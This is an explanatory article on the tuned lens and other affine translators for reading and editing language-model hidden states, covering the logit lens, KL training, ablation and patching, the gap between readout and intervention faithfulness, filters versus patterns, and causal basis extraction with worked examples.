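# Affine translators such as the tuned lens as tools for causal intervention in language models

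## Hidden states, lenses and affine translators

The tuned lens is a method for reading the unfinished predictions inside a language model. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), process it in a stack of layers, and output a probability for every token that could come next. Between layers, the model holds one vector of numbers for each token. The tuned lens converts a vector from the middle of the stack into a probability distribution over next tokens using an affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

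Affine translators belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its outputs. Researchers in this branch read a model's internal vectors and also edit them. They change a vector in the middle of a run, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the new output with the old one. A translator built for reading also contains directions along which moving the vector raises or lowers the translator's probability for a given token. Experiments between 2023 and 2026 tested whether the model's own output changes in the same way.

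### The residual stream

The vector that a transformer holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state. In Llama-2-7B, a mid-sized open model, it has 4,096 entries. Each layer computes an update from the hidden state and adds it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the hidden state that enters layer l, and Fₗ(hₗ) is what the layer adds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, split the update into two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Because of attention, Fₗ also depends on the hidden states of earlier tokens, which the notation Fₗ(hₗ) omits.

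Since every layer only adds, the hidden state at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus all the updates so far. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model normalises the sum (an operation called LayerNorm) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U, which gives one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Seen from layer l, the whole remaining computation is

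logits = LayerNorm[hₗ + (sum of all later updates)] W_U

The later updates are not constants. Each depends on the hidden state that reaches its layer, and so, through the chain, on hₗ itself.

### The logit lens

The simplest way to read hₗ is to set the sum of later updates to zero:

LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm[hₗ] W_U

The logit lens, introduced in 2020, decodes an intermediate hidden state with the model's own final layer norm and unembedding, so it needs no training. On GPT-2, where it was first tried, its output distributions approach the final prediction more or less steadily from layer to layer. It works as well as it does because all layers add to one shared vector, and nothing forces a layer to change the coordinates in which that vector is written.

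The logit lens does badly on some models. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, two openly available models, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. On a sample text, it produced nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even in an extended version that kept the model's last layer in place.

### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

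Two defects account for much of this, and the tuned lens corrects them one at a time. The first is the zero. If the later layers add, on average, something far from zero, then a hidden state without that average is unlike anything the final normalisation and unembedding normally receive. The remedy is a learned constant vector bₗ in place of the missing updates:

LogitLens(hₗ + bₗ)

The second defect is drift. Layers differ in how they lay out information, and the documentation of the software library, *Tuned Lens*, describes the representations as possibly rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next. Belrose and colleagues measured the drift in Pythia 12B, one of a family of open research models, by comparing the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers (tables of how the entries vary together). The matrices grew less alike as the distance between layers increased,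 and the final layer's often differed sharply from those before it. A few entries with very large variance, which appear at some layers and not at others, made the mismatch worse. A constant cannot undo a rotation, so the second correction is a learned square matrix Aₗ:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The pair (Aₗ, bₗ) is the translator for layer l. When Aₗ is the identity matrix and bₗ is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Writing Aₗhₗ + bₗ as hₗ + (Aₗ − I)hₗ + bₗ shows that the translator replaces everything the later layers would have added with a linear function of the current hidden state, (Aₗ − I)hₗ, plus a constant, bₗ.

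Belrose and colleagues chose to learn a translator for each layer rather than a new unembedding. An unembedding matrix needs a row or column for every vocabulary token, of which there are from 50,000 to more than 250,000, whereas a translator's matrix has only as many rows and columns as the hidden state has dimensions. In their trials, new unembeddings also took considerably longer to train and often made worse predictions.

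### The training loss

Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ until the lens's distribution is close to the model's own final distribution. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a model distribution p and a lens distribution q it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q(v)]

with the sum running over all tokens v. Take the text "The Colosseum is in" and a vocabulary of just two tokens, "Rome" and "Paris". Suppose the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the lens 0.6 and 0.4. "Rome" contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6), about 0.53, and "Paris" contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4), which is −0.20, so the divergence is 0.33 bits. A lens that had the two the wrong way round, with 0.1 for "Rome" and 0.9 for "Paris", would score 2.54 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric: with model and lens exchanged, the first example gives 0.45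 bits.

The loss for a translator is KL(model's final distribution ‖ tuned lens's distribution), averaged over a large body of text, and the model stays frozen. The model supplies the target, so no labeling is needed. This target is also preferable to the true next token, because a map trained on the true next token could use information in the hidden state that the model leaves unused. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trains some of its lenses to match the true distribution, and similarly notes that such lenses may bring out mechanisms that the model does not use. The choice was deliberate, because the purpose of the study was to find what information exists in the hidden states.

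In the 2023 recipe, every translator starts as the identity, so training begins from the logit lens. Training runs for 250 optimisation steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth, on models of up to 20 billion parameters. Perplexity expresses uncertainty about the true next token as an equivalent number of equally likely tokens. The tuned lens was also less biased. To measure bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over the dataset, once for the lens and once for the model, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. This means the lens's average probabilities were too low by a factor of 16 to 32, taking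 a geometric mean weighted by the model's probabilities. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by only 0.0068 bits.

A test on Pythia 12B gave the drift account some support. A translator trained for one layer lost little accuracy when applied to neighbouring layers, and the loss was larger the less the covariance matrices of the two layers resembled each other (a rank correlation of −0.78). The method also works in models without attention. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs that also build up their output by adding updates, and again found lower perplexity than with the logit lens.

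### Tuned lenses in 2026

The training method has changed little. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained translators on models of up to 3 billion parameters with the same number of steps and tokens but a lower learning rate. They then tested how well the models did on nineteen tasks when answers were read off after only some of the layers. They add that such readouts measure how accessible a prediction is and do not by themselves identify the layers that compute it. *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) applies the same objective to Indian languages. Its stated reason is that earlier lenses had been tried mostly on English.

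Affine translators do not always improve on the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) compares the two on models that take in images as a series of visual tokens. With translators trained as closely as possible to the 2023 recipe, the share of interpretable readouts was 1.8 percentage points higher than with the logit lens in one pairing of language model and image encoder, and lower in the other three.

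Translators for large models take a lot of computation to train. A full matrix for a hidden state of 4,096 entries has nearly 17 million parameters, and an exact KL divergence requires a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduce both requirements. Their translator is the identity plus a "low-rank" correction, the product of two thin matrices, which has about 3 per cent as many parameters at the setting they recommend. To reduce the computation further, they use losses that evaluate the divergence on only a selection of tokens. These changes allowed them to train 482 lenses on LLaMA-3.3-70B, attached to the residual stream and to the inputs and outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts.

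They used the lenses in three ways. One was to detect prompt injections, hostile instructions hidden in a prompt, from how the decoded predictions change across layers. Another was to choose the layer at which to add a missing fact to the residual stream, though the lens did not determine the content of the edit. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the layer chosen with the lens achieved 82 per cent of the best possible gain, against 66 per cent for the final layer.

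The third use was finding the parts of a model responsible for toxic text. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the lenses showed the least toxicity in the outputs of the feed-forward networks, yet subtracting a toxicity direction there reduced toxic text the most. Across component types, the ranking by measured toxicity and the ranking by how much the edit reduced toxic text had a correlation of −0.43. The subtracted direction came from the unembedding, not from a translator, so the result concerns where to edit and doesn't show whether a translator's own directions are good ones to edit along.

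### Kinds of edit

An edit is a deliberate change to a hidden state, after which the rest of the model runs as usual. Some tools now combine it with reading: *MicroLens* (2026), a viewer for the residual stream, makes every hidden state in its grid both readable and editable. Most of the edits in experiments on lenses act along a direction, given by a vector v of length one. The component of a hidden state along v is the dot product v·h, and to give it a new value c one computes

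h′ = h + (c − v·h) v

which leaves everything at right angles to v as it was. The common kinds of edit differ in the choice of c.

| Edit | New value of the component along v |
|---|---|
| Mean ablation | Its average over a dataset |
| Resampling ablation | Its value on another text, drawn at random |
| Copying from another prompt | Its value on a prompt chosen for the purpose |
| Adding a direction | Its old value plus a fixed amount |

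An ablation removes the information along a direction v. Mean ablation replaces the component along v with its average, so if the component is 5 on the present text and 2 on average, the edit subtracts 3v. If the component were 2 on every text, the edit would change nothing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) thus observes that mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the dataset. Both also keep the model nearer to its usual hidden states than the older practice of replacing values with zeros, since zero has no special meaning in most of these vectors.

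*The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts the average value, from resampling ablation, which inserts many different values and averages their effects. If a component's output is always either +1 or −1, its average is 0, a value the model never produces, and later layers may respond to 0 differently than to either real value.

The usual way to steer a model is to add a direction to its hidden state. Paulo and colleagues computed the direction by taking the average hidden state on answers that show some behaviour and subtracting the average on answers that do not. They multiplied this difference by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and added the result while the model ran. A large multiplier can move the hidden state well outside the range that ordinary text produces.

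Copying values from another prompt, often called activation patching, allows the most specific tests, and it can replace a whole hidden state or a single component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of saving a model's internal values on "The Louvre is in" and writing some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", those values carry information about the landmark. Patching only tests for information that differs between the two prompts, so using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence as the source would instead locate values that carry the prompt's language.

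A weak effect is harder to interpret than a strong one, because an ablation can understate the importance of what it removes. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that some attention heads compensate when an edit disrupts others. In one study, this compensation made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

### Readout-faithful and intervention-faithful

A translator is trained only on unedited hidden states that the model produced on ordinary text. The loss compares the lens's output with the model's on one hidden state at a time, so it doesn't measure whether the lens captures the change in output between two states. A low loss shows that the lens is readout-faithful, meaning that its output matches the model's on unedited hidden states. A lens is intervention-faithful if, when an edit changes a hidden state h to h′, the difference between the lens's outputs on h and h′ matches the difference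 between the model's outputs.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) formally defines intervention faithfulness for probes, which are linear maps trained to predict some quantity, such as a person's year of birth, from a hidden state. An edit along the probe's direction shifts the represented quantity by a chosen amount, and the probe is faithful to the extent that the model's new output is correct for the shifted quantity. The paper distinguishes this from decodability, the ability to predict the quantity, which a probe can have even if the model does not use the probe's direction. The standard for a probe is a correct answer known in advance, whereas the standard for a lens, whose target is the model's output, is the model's actual response to the edit.

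Training a translator to match the model's output on ordinary text leaves much of its matrix undetermined. On GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained one translator with a full matrix and another with a low-rank correction, and at the final layer the second came within 7 per cent of the first in KL divergence. Cutting the full translator down to the same rank after training raised the divergence by 54 per cent, so the low-rank translator was not a compressed copy of the full one. They attribute this to the fact that two matrices need to agree only on the hidden states the model actually produces, and only in ways that affect the output distribution. An edit can create a hidden state outside that set, and the two translators may then predict different effects.

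Barez and colleagues regard the logit lens and the tuned lens as primarily decoding tools and write that usefulness for intervention is "largely absent" from both. Yet the 2023 work on the tuned lens already included a causal test with a favourable result. The test was based on an algorithm called causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that most affect the lens so that researchers can ablate them in the model. Researchers cannot settle this disagreement from the training loss, which is computed on unedited hidden states. They need experiments on edited states to learn whether the fitted map also predicts what an edit will do.

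## Why a map that predicts well can mislead an edit

The linear map that predicts a model's output from a hidden state with the lowest error can still mispredict the effect of an edit, while a map with much higher error predicts it correctly. An example with a two-entry hidden state shows how this happens. The example uses squared error instead of the KL divergence, so that the best map can be found with a short calculation.

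### A worked example

Suppose that a token's hidden state at some layer consists of two numbers, s and c. Over a large body of text each has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two are independent. The layers above compute a single output:

y = 2s + 3w

The number w is not part of this token's hidden state. A later attention layer brings it in from an earlier token. It also has mean 0 and variance 1, and in ordinary text it goes together with c:

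w = 0.8c + noise

The noise is independent of s and c and has variance 0.36. A relation like this arises easily. If w encodes how formal the text is, and the model stores it at an earlier token, a lower layer may already have copied a rough version of it into c. The layers above use w but not c.

Substituting for w gives y = 2s + 2.4c + 3 × noise. The best linear readout of y from the hidden state is therefore 2s + 2.4c, with a mean squared error of 9 × 0.36 = 3.24. An edit to this token cannot change w, which comes from elsewhere, so the map of true effects is 2s. This map predicts y much less accurately, with a mean squared error of 9, because it omits 3w.

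| | Error on ordinary text | Change in y when an edit raises c by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best readout, 2s + 2.4c | 3.24 | 2.4 |
| Map of true effects, 2s | 9 | 0 |
| The model | – | 0 |

The variance of y is 13, so the best readout accounts for 75 per cent of it and the map of true effects for 31 per cent. Anyone comparing the two by prediction error would pick the readout, even though it is the worse guide to editing.

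In an experiment, the failure can look like a partial success. Suppose a researcher wants to raise y by 1 and makes the shortest edit that should do this according to the best readout. The edit adds 0.20 to s and 0.25 to c. The model's output rises by 0.41, all of it because of s. The output moves in the predicted direction, but by less than half the predicted amount.

Fitting the map on more text would not help. Suppose a second model computes y = 2s + 2.4c + 3n, where n has the same distribution as the noise and arrives from an earlier token. On unedited text, hidden states and outputs have exactly the same joint distribution in both models, so every fitting procedure returns the same map for both. But raising c by 1 changes y by 2.4 in the second model and by 0 in the first. This argument holds for any loss, including the KL divergence.

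The problem remains even if the lens is fitted to the model's own output rather than to the true next token. In the example, y is the model's own output, and the readout still gains accuracy from a coordinate that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues motivate their causal tests with earlier findings that probes can rely on features unrelated to the model's performance.

The edit also breaks the usual relation between c and w, and can produce a high c with a low w, which is rare in ordinary text. In a real network, this may disturb the later layers. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the term "spoofing" for cases where a replacement value inserts information that conflicts with the rest of the network.

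The gap between prediction and editing has three sources: information that arrives later from other tokens, correlated coordinates combined with regularisation, and nonlinear layers above. The worked example includes only the first of these.

### Information from other tokens

For a general hidden state h, write the output as y = Jh + z. The matrix J gives the true effects of edits at this token, and z is everything that arrives from other tokens. The least-squares map is then

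Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹ = J + Cov(z, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the hidden state and Cov(y, h) holds the covariances between output and hidden state. In the worked example, J is (2, 0) and the extra term is (0, 2.4). Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias.

In a transformer, the extra term is rarely zero because the tokens of one text share a subject, a language and a style. The term can also hide effects. If the layers above computed y = 2s − 2.4c + 3w, the direct effect of c and its association with w would cancel, and the best readout would be 2s. A researcher who used this readout to find important directions would miss c, although raising c by 1 lowers the output by 2.4.

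The accuracy of the readout's prediction depends heavily on which tokens the edit changes. If the researcher also edited the earlier token that w comes from, w could change too, and the prediction might be more accurate.

### Correlated coordinates and regularisation

Now remove w, so that y = 2s exactly, and let s and c have a correlation of 0.8. Ordinary least squares still recovers 2s, because c adds nothing once s is known. Regularisation changes this. It penalises large weights, usually so that a fit depends less on the particular data, and the most common form (ridge regression) adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the error. With a multiple of 0.2, the best readout becomes

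1.4s + 0.4c

The penalised map has an error of 0.136, against a variance of 4 for y, so it accounts for almost 97 per cent of the variance. But it predicts that raising c by 1 raises the output by 0.4, when the true effect is zero, and it understates the effect of s. The penalty favours two moderate weights over one large weight, and because s and c are correlated, moving some weight from s to c adds little error. In the extreme case where c is an exact copy of s, the maps 2s, 2c and s + c all have zero error. The penalty then selects s + c, because its squared weights have the smallest sum, regardless of which coordinate the model uses.

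The tuned lens has a penalty of this kind, a weight decay of 10⁻³ in the 2023 recipe. It doesn't pull the translator towards zero. The software stores the translator as the identity plus a learned matrix and applies the decay to the learned part, so, as Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, point out, the pull is towards the identity. A single coordinate shows the consequence. If its variance is v, its true multiplier is j and the strength of the penalty is λ, least squares with a pull towards 1 gives the multiplier

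(vj + λ) / (v + λ)

When v is much larger than λ, this is close to j. When v equals λ, it is halfway between j and 1, and when v is much smaller, it is close to 1 whatever the value of j. A translator therefore tends to keep behaving like the logit lens in directions along which ordinary hidden states hardly vary. This has little effect on prediction accuracy, because such directions contribute little to the output on ordinary text. But an edit can move the hidden state much further along such a direction than ordinary text does, and there the lens's prediction reflects its starting point more than evidence about the model.

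Leaving out the penalty does not always solve the problem. Emneby and colleagues found that unpenalised probes can put most of their weight on directions that have almost no effect on the output.

### Nonlinear layers above

The remaining source of error is nonlinearity in the layers above, which matters even with one coordinate, no penalty and no other tokens. Suppose those layers compute y = h³, and h is always +1 or −1 on ordinary text. The line y = h then predicts the output perfectly. It also correctly predicts the effect of changing h from 1 to −1, as copying a value from another prompt could. But changing h from 1 to 1.1 raises the model's output by 0.331, while the line predicts 0.1. This readout is therefore intervention-faithful for the copied value but not for the small addition.

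The best line does match the average effect of small edits when h follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, because the least-squares slope then equals the average derivative of the function. For y = h³ and a Gaussian h with mean 0 and variance 1, both are 3. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this result, due to the statistician Charles Stein, to explain the Jacobian lens, which reads a hidden state with the average derivative of late hidden states with respect to that state, instead of a fitted matrix.

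The proof is an integration by parts. For a smooth density p, the average derivative of f equals minus the average of f(h) multiplied by the derivative of log p(h). For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the derivative of log p(h) is −(h − μ)/σ², so the average derivative is Cov(f(h), h)/σ², which is the least-squares slope. In several dimensions the same steps give

average Jacobian = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

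For other distributions, the two sides differ by the covariance between the output and the amount by which the derivative of log p departs from the Gaussian formula. Yan and colleagues measured the errors from nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian hidden states at each layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model. Both errors were smaller in layers closer to the model's output.

Equality on average guarantees little about any single edit. With y = h³, the average slope is 3, but the slope is 0 at h = 0 and 12 at h = 2. The theorem also assumes that the output depends only on the one hidden state, so it leaves out the bias from w in the worked example, which remains even when the distribution is Gaussian.

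### When the gap vanishes

The least-squares map gives the correct average effect of small edits under these conditions:

- Whatever arrives from other tokens is uncorrelated with the hidden state.
- The fit has ample data and no penalty, and no coordinate is an exact combination of the others.
- The layers above act linearly, or the hidden states are Gaussian.

For the map to be right about every edit, large or small, the layers above must be linear.

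After the last layer, these conditions no longer matter. No attention layer remains to bring in information from other tokens, and the only steps left are the normalisation and the unembedding, which the lens shares with the model. If its translator is the identity, the lens performs the same remaining computation as the model and responds to any edit exactly as the model does. The earlier the lens is applied, the more layers remain, and each one can bring in information from other tokens and adds another nonlinear step.

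### Four edits from one readout

Even a readout that is accurate for every edit doesn't determine which edit to make. A readout assigns a number to each hidden state, and many different changes to the hidden state raise that number by the same amount but have different side effects.

Take a translator with the matrix

A = [1 1; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows, and leave out the constant and the normalisation. It turns the hidden state (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + h₂, h₂). Let the unembedding have the row u = (1, 0) for "Rome" and (0.5, −0.5) for "Paris". The logit of "Rome" is then h₁ + h₂, and that of "Paris" is 0.5h₁. Let the two coordinates be uncorrelated in ordinary text, with variances of 4 and 1, and suppose that the model responds to edits exactly as the lens predicts. Each edit in the table raises the logit of "Rome" by 1.

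| Method | Direction | Edit | Change in "Paris" | What the edit holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transposed direction | Aᵀu | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.25 | No other logit; it is the shortest edit |
| Pseudoinverse of the whole readout | the "Rome" column of R⁺ | (0, 1) | 0 | All other logits, as nearly as possible |
| Inverse translator | A⁻¹u | (1, 0) | +0.5 | Final-layer components at right angles to u |
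| Covariance-weighted pattern | ΣAᵀu | (0.8, 0.2) | +0.4 | Linear features uncorrelated with the logit of "Rome" |

The transposed direction Aᵀu, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged, is the gradient of the token's logit, here (1, 1). Moving along it raises that logit the most for an edit of a given length. The direction does not depend on other tokens, so the edit can change their logits too. The logit of "Paris" rises by 0.25 because its gradient, (0.5, 0), is not at right angles to (1, 1).

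Raising the logit of "Rome" without changing the other tokens' logits requires the readout for the whole vocabulary. The gradients of all tokens form the rows of a matrix R, and its pseudoinverse R⁺ generalises the inverse to matrices of any shape. The "Rome" column of R⁺ is the shortest edit that comes as close as possible to raising "Rome" by 1 and changing nothing else. With two tokens and two dimensions, the edit achieves this exactly. A real vocabulary has many times more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so some of the other logits must change, and the pseudoinverse minimises the sum of squared deviations from the target. One method of steering text with a lens takes this approach.

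The inverse translator gives the change at the present layer that would appear at the final layer as a step along u. In the example, A⁻¹u is (1, 0), and "Paris" rises by 0.5 because the two unembedding rows overlap by that amount. Lawson and colleagues used the inverse for whole vectors. They trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) on translated hidden states, then mapped its outputs back by subtracting the translator's constant and multiplying by the inverse matrix. For an edit, the constant cancels because it is the same before and after.

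The transpose and the inverse treat weak directions in opposite ways. Suppose a translator multiplies some coordinate by 0.01 because it helps little with prediction. The transpose shrinks that coordinate's share of the direction by a factor of 100, while the inverse increases it by a factor of 100, along with any error in the fitted 0.01. The two methods agree when the matrix is a pure rotation, because a rotation's inverse is its transpose, but translators also stretch and shear.

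Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, draw the same distinction for directions transferred from one language model to another. If a matrix M maps hidden states of model A to those of model B, a displacement δ in A becomes Mδ in B. Transferring a readout direction from A to B instead requires the transpose of the map from B back to A. They fitted affine maps between three models on neutral text and transferred each kind of direction by its own rule. The transferred readouts kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance accuracy of the target model's own readouts. The transferred displacements achieved 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect of the target's own displacements, and did less well than the readouts in 11 of 12 pairings of models and concepts. The maps were less accurate on texts about the concepts than on neutral text, which may explain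 part of the loss.

### Reading weights and writing patterns

The covariance-weighted pattern comes from neuroscience. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, wanted to prevent a mistake in the analysis of brain recordings, where researchers took a large weight in a classifier as a sign that the corresponding sensor or brain region carried the signal. Their simplest example has two channels. One records the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance:

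x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best way to read s is to compute x₁ − x₂, which uses the weights (1, −1). The weight on x₂ is as large in magnitude as the weight on x₁, although x₂ contains no signal, because subtracting x₂ cancels the heartbeat. Haufe and colleagues call such a weight vector a filter. The pattern describes how the signal appears in the channels, and here it is (1, 0).

Suppose a network stores s and d in this form and a researcher wants to raise s by 1. Adding the pattern (1, 0) does this without changing d. Adding the scaled filter (0.5, −0.5) also raises x₁ − x₂ by 1, but it lowers d by 0.5. Parts of the network that read only s respond identically to both edits, but the second edit also affects any part that reads d from x₂.

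In another of their examples, the weights match the signal even less. Two classes differ only in x₁, and the pattern is again (1, 0). x₂ alone has almost no relation to the class, but because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the best classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. Its score has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone.

If w is the filter and Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, the pattern is proportional to Σw, the covariance of each channel with the filter's output. For a token in a lens, the filter is Aᵀu and the pattern is ΣAᵀu. Dividing ΣAᵀu by the variance of the logit gives the average change in the hidden state that accompanies a rise of 1 in the logit on ordinary text. If all coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the filter and pattern point in the same direction.

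For several filters at once, placed as the columns of a matrix W, the patterns are the columns of

ΣW Σ_r⁻¹

where Σ_r is the covariance matrix of the readouts. When there are as many independent readouts as dimensions, Σ cancels and the formula reduces to the inverse of Wᵀ. In the example with two tokens, calculating the patterns for "Rome" and "Paris" together therefore gives the pseudoinverse edit (0, 1) for "Rome", whereas the pattern for "Rome" alone is (0.8, 0.2). The joint calculation separates the change in "Rome" from the change in "Paris" that usually accompanies it. With fewer readouts than dimensions, Haufe and colleagues note, patterns and pseudoinverse generally differ.

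Inside trained networks, filters and patterns point in substantially different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes on two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, where each probe separates two classes of hidden states. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern, which would be 1 for identical directions, was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The pattern had almost the same direction as the difference between the two class means, with a median cosine of 0.99. It also changed less than the weights when the probe was trained on different portions of the data.

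In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared patterns and filters with a known direction in image classifiers. They added artificial features to pictures, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. The difference between a network's internal values with and without the feature gave the true direction. In every convolutional layer they tested, on three datasets, patterns lay closer to the true direction, while filters were better at separating pictures with the feature from pictures without it. A toy case in the same paper shows that patterns and filters scale in opposite directions when units change. If the coordinate that carries the signal is multiplied by 1,000, a step along it must become 1,000 times larger to have the same effect, whereas the weight that reads it must become 1,000 times smaller.

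Sadeghi and Becker tested the effect on a language model's output using a series of directions from a covariance-adjusted classifier (a filter) to the difference between class means (its pattern). In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, they used each direction both to detect a concept and to steer, and compared the directions' steering effects when they disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. In all three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. This held in 59 of 60 cases in a sweep over ten depths.

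How much using the wrong direction weakened steering depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction that detected the concept best had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two had 27 to 56 per cent more effect than the difference of means. The advantage of these intermediate directions shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for detection and steering. The evidence that detection and steering favour different directions is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly where the best steering direction lies.

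Using a readout's pattern instead of its weights cannot fix a readout that misdescribes what the model computes. In the worked example with s, c and w, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the best readout's pattern is the same as its weights, (2, 2.4). More than half of the predicted effect of an edit along it comes from changing c, and that part does not occur. When s and c have a correlation of 0.8 and the model computes 2s, the correct readout is (2, 0) and its pattern is proportional to (2, 1.6). Adding this pattern raises c along with s, as ordinary text would. The resulting hidden state is more typical than one where only s was edited, but any other output that depends on c also changes.

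## Causal basis extraction: the first causal test of the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues based their causal test of the tuned lens on the view that an interpretation of a network should predict what happens when someone changes the network's weights or internal values. They tested two properties:

1. Directions that matter to the lens should matter to the model. If an edit along some direction changes the lens's output a lot, it should also change the model's output a lot.
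2. These directions should matter in the same way. If an edit doubles the probability that the lens gives to "dog", the model's probability for "dog" should change similarly.

The first property concerns only the size of the change. A lens has this property even if ablating a direction shifts the lens's prediction towards "dog" and the model's towards "cat", as long as both shifts are large. The second property, which Belrose and colleagues call stimulus-response alignment, is closer to intervention faithfulness.

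Testing either property requires a list of directions that matter to the lens, which causal basis extraction provides.

### Influence

The algorithm scores a direction by its influence, the average change in the output distribution when one ablates the direction. For a lens f and a vector v of length one,

influence(v) = average over h of KL( f(h) ‖ f(h with v ablated) )

where h runs over hidden states from ordinary text. The same formula gives the influence on the model if f stands for the model's remaining layers.

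Belrose and colleagues use mean ablation because a probe can use a large, nearly constant component in place of a constant term. Suppose the component is always close to 10 and the lens multiplies it by 0.5, adding about 5 to some token's logit. Setting the component to zero would lower this logit by about 5 on every text, so the direction would appear important even though it carries no information about the text. Mean ablation leaves the component near 10, so the direction's measured influence is close to zero.

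Influence depends on how strongly the lens weights a direction and on how much ordinary hidden states vary along it. In a lens with only two tokens, "Rome" and "Paris", the component along v might equal the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If the component is +2 on half of all texts and −2 on the other half, the lens gives one token a probability of 0.88 and the other 0.12. Ablation sets the component to 0 and both probabilities to 0.5, so the influence is 0.47 bits. If the component is +0.2 or −0.2 instead, the influence is 0.007 bits, even though the lens gives the direction the same weight.

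### The search for directions

An earlier method, amnesic probing, looks for the direction whose removal most reduces a model's accuracy. It yields a single direction. To obtain many, Belrose and colleagues borrowed an idea from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance in a dataset, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Causal basis extraction does the same with influence in place of variance:

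1. Collect hidden states at one layer for 131,072 tokens of text, half as many as in one training step for a translator.
2. Find the unit vector with the highest influence on the lens.
3. Among the vectors at right angles to every direction found so far, find the one with the highest influence. Repeat until there are as many directions as the hidden state has entries.
4. Sort the directions by influence.

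Unlike principal component analysis, finding the most influential directions has no exact solution in matrix algebra, so each search uses L-BFGS, a numerical optimiser that estimates the function's curvature from the gradients at recent steps. The searches start from the singular vectors of the probe (the translator combined with the unembedding). These are orthogonal directions ranked by how strongly the probe stretches them, so they are a reasonable first guess at what affects the lens. L-BFGS can stop at a direction that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so a later search may find a more influential direction than an earlier one. The final sort corrects the order when this happens.

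The search never runs the model's later layers, because steps 2 and 3 use the influence on the lens. The algorithm still takes a lot of computation because it runs one search for each entry of the hidden state at each layer. A full analysis takes about 24,600 searches in Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 entries. It would take about 184,000 in Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers and 5,120 entries. Belrose and colleagues call the algorithm computationally intensive and suggest that finding several directions per search might help.

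### Influence on the lens and on the model

For the first property, they applied the algorithm to the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. They ran the model on a random sample of texts and stored the hidden states at that layer. They then ablated each direction in turn in the stored states, at every position simultaneously, and ran the remaining layers. A direction's influence on the model is the KL divergence between the original and new output distributions, averaged over positions.

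The two influences had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.89. This measure compares only how the two influences rank the directions, and equals 1 when the rankings are the same. No direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model. This is encouraging because a lens that relied on a coordinate the model ignores, as in the worked example with s, c and w, should produce such a direction.

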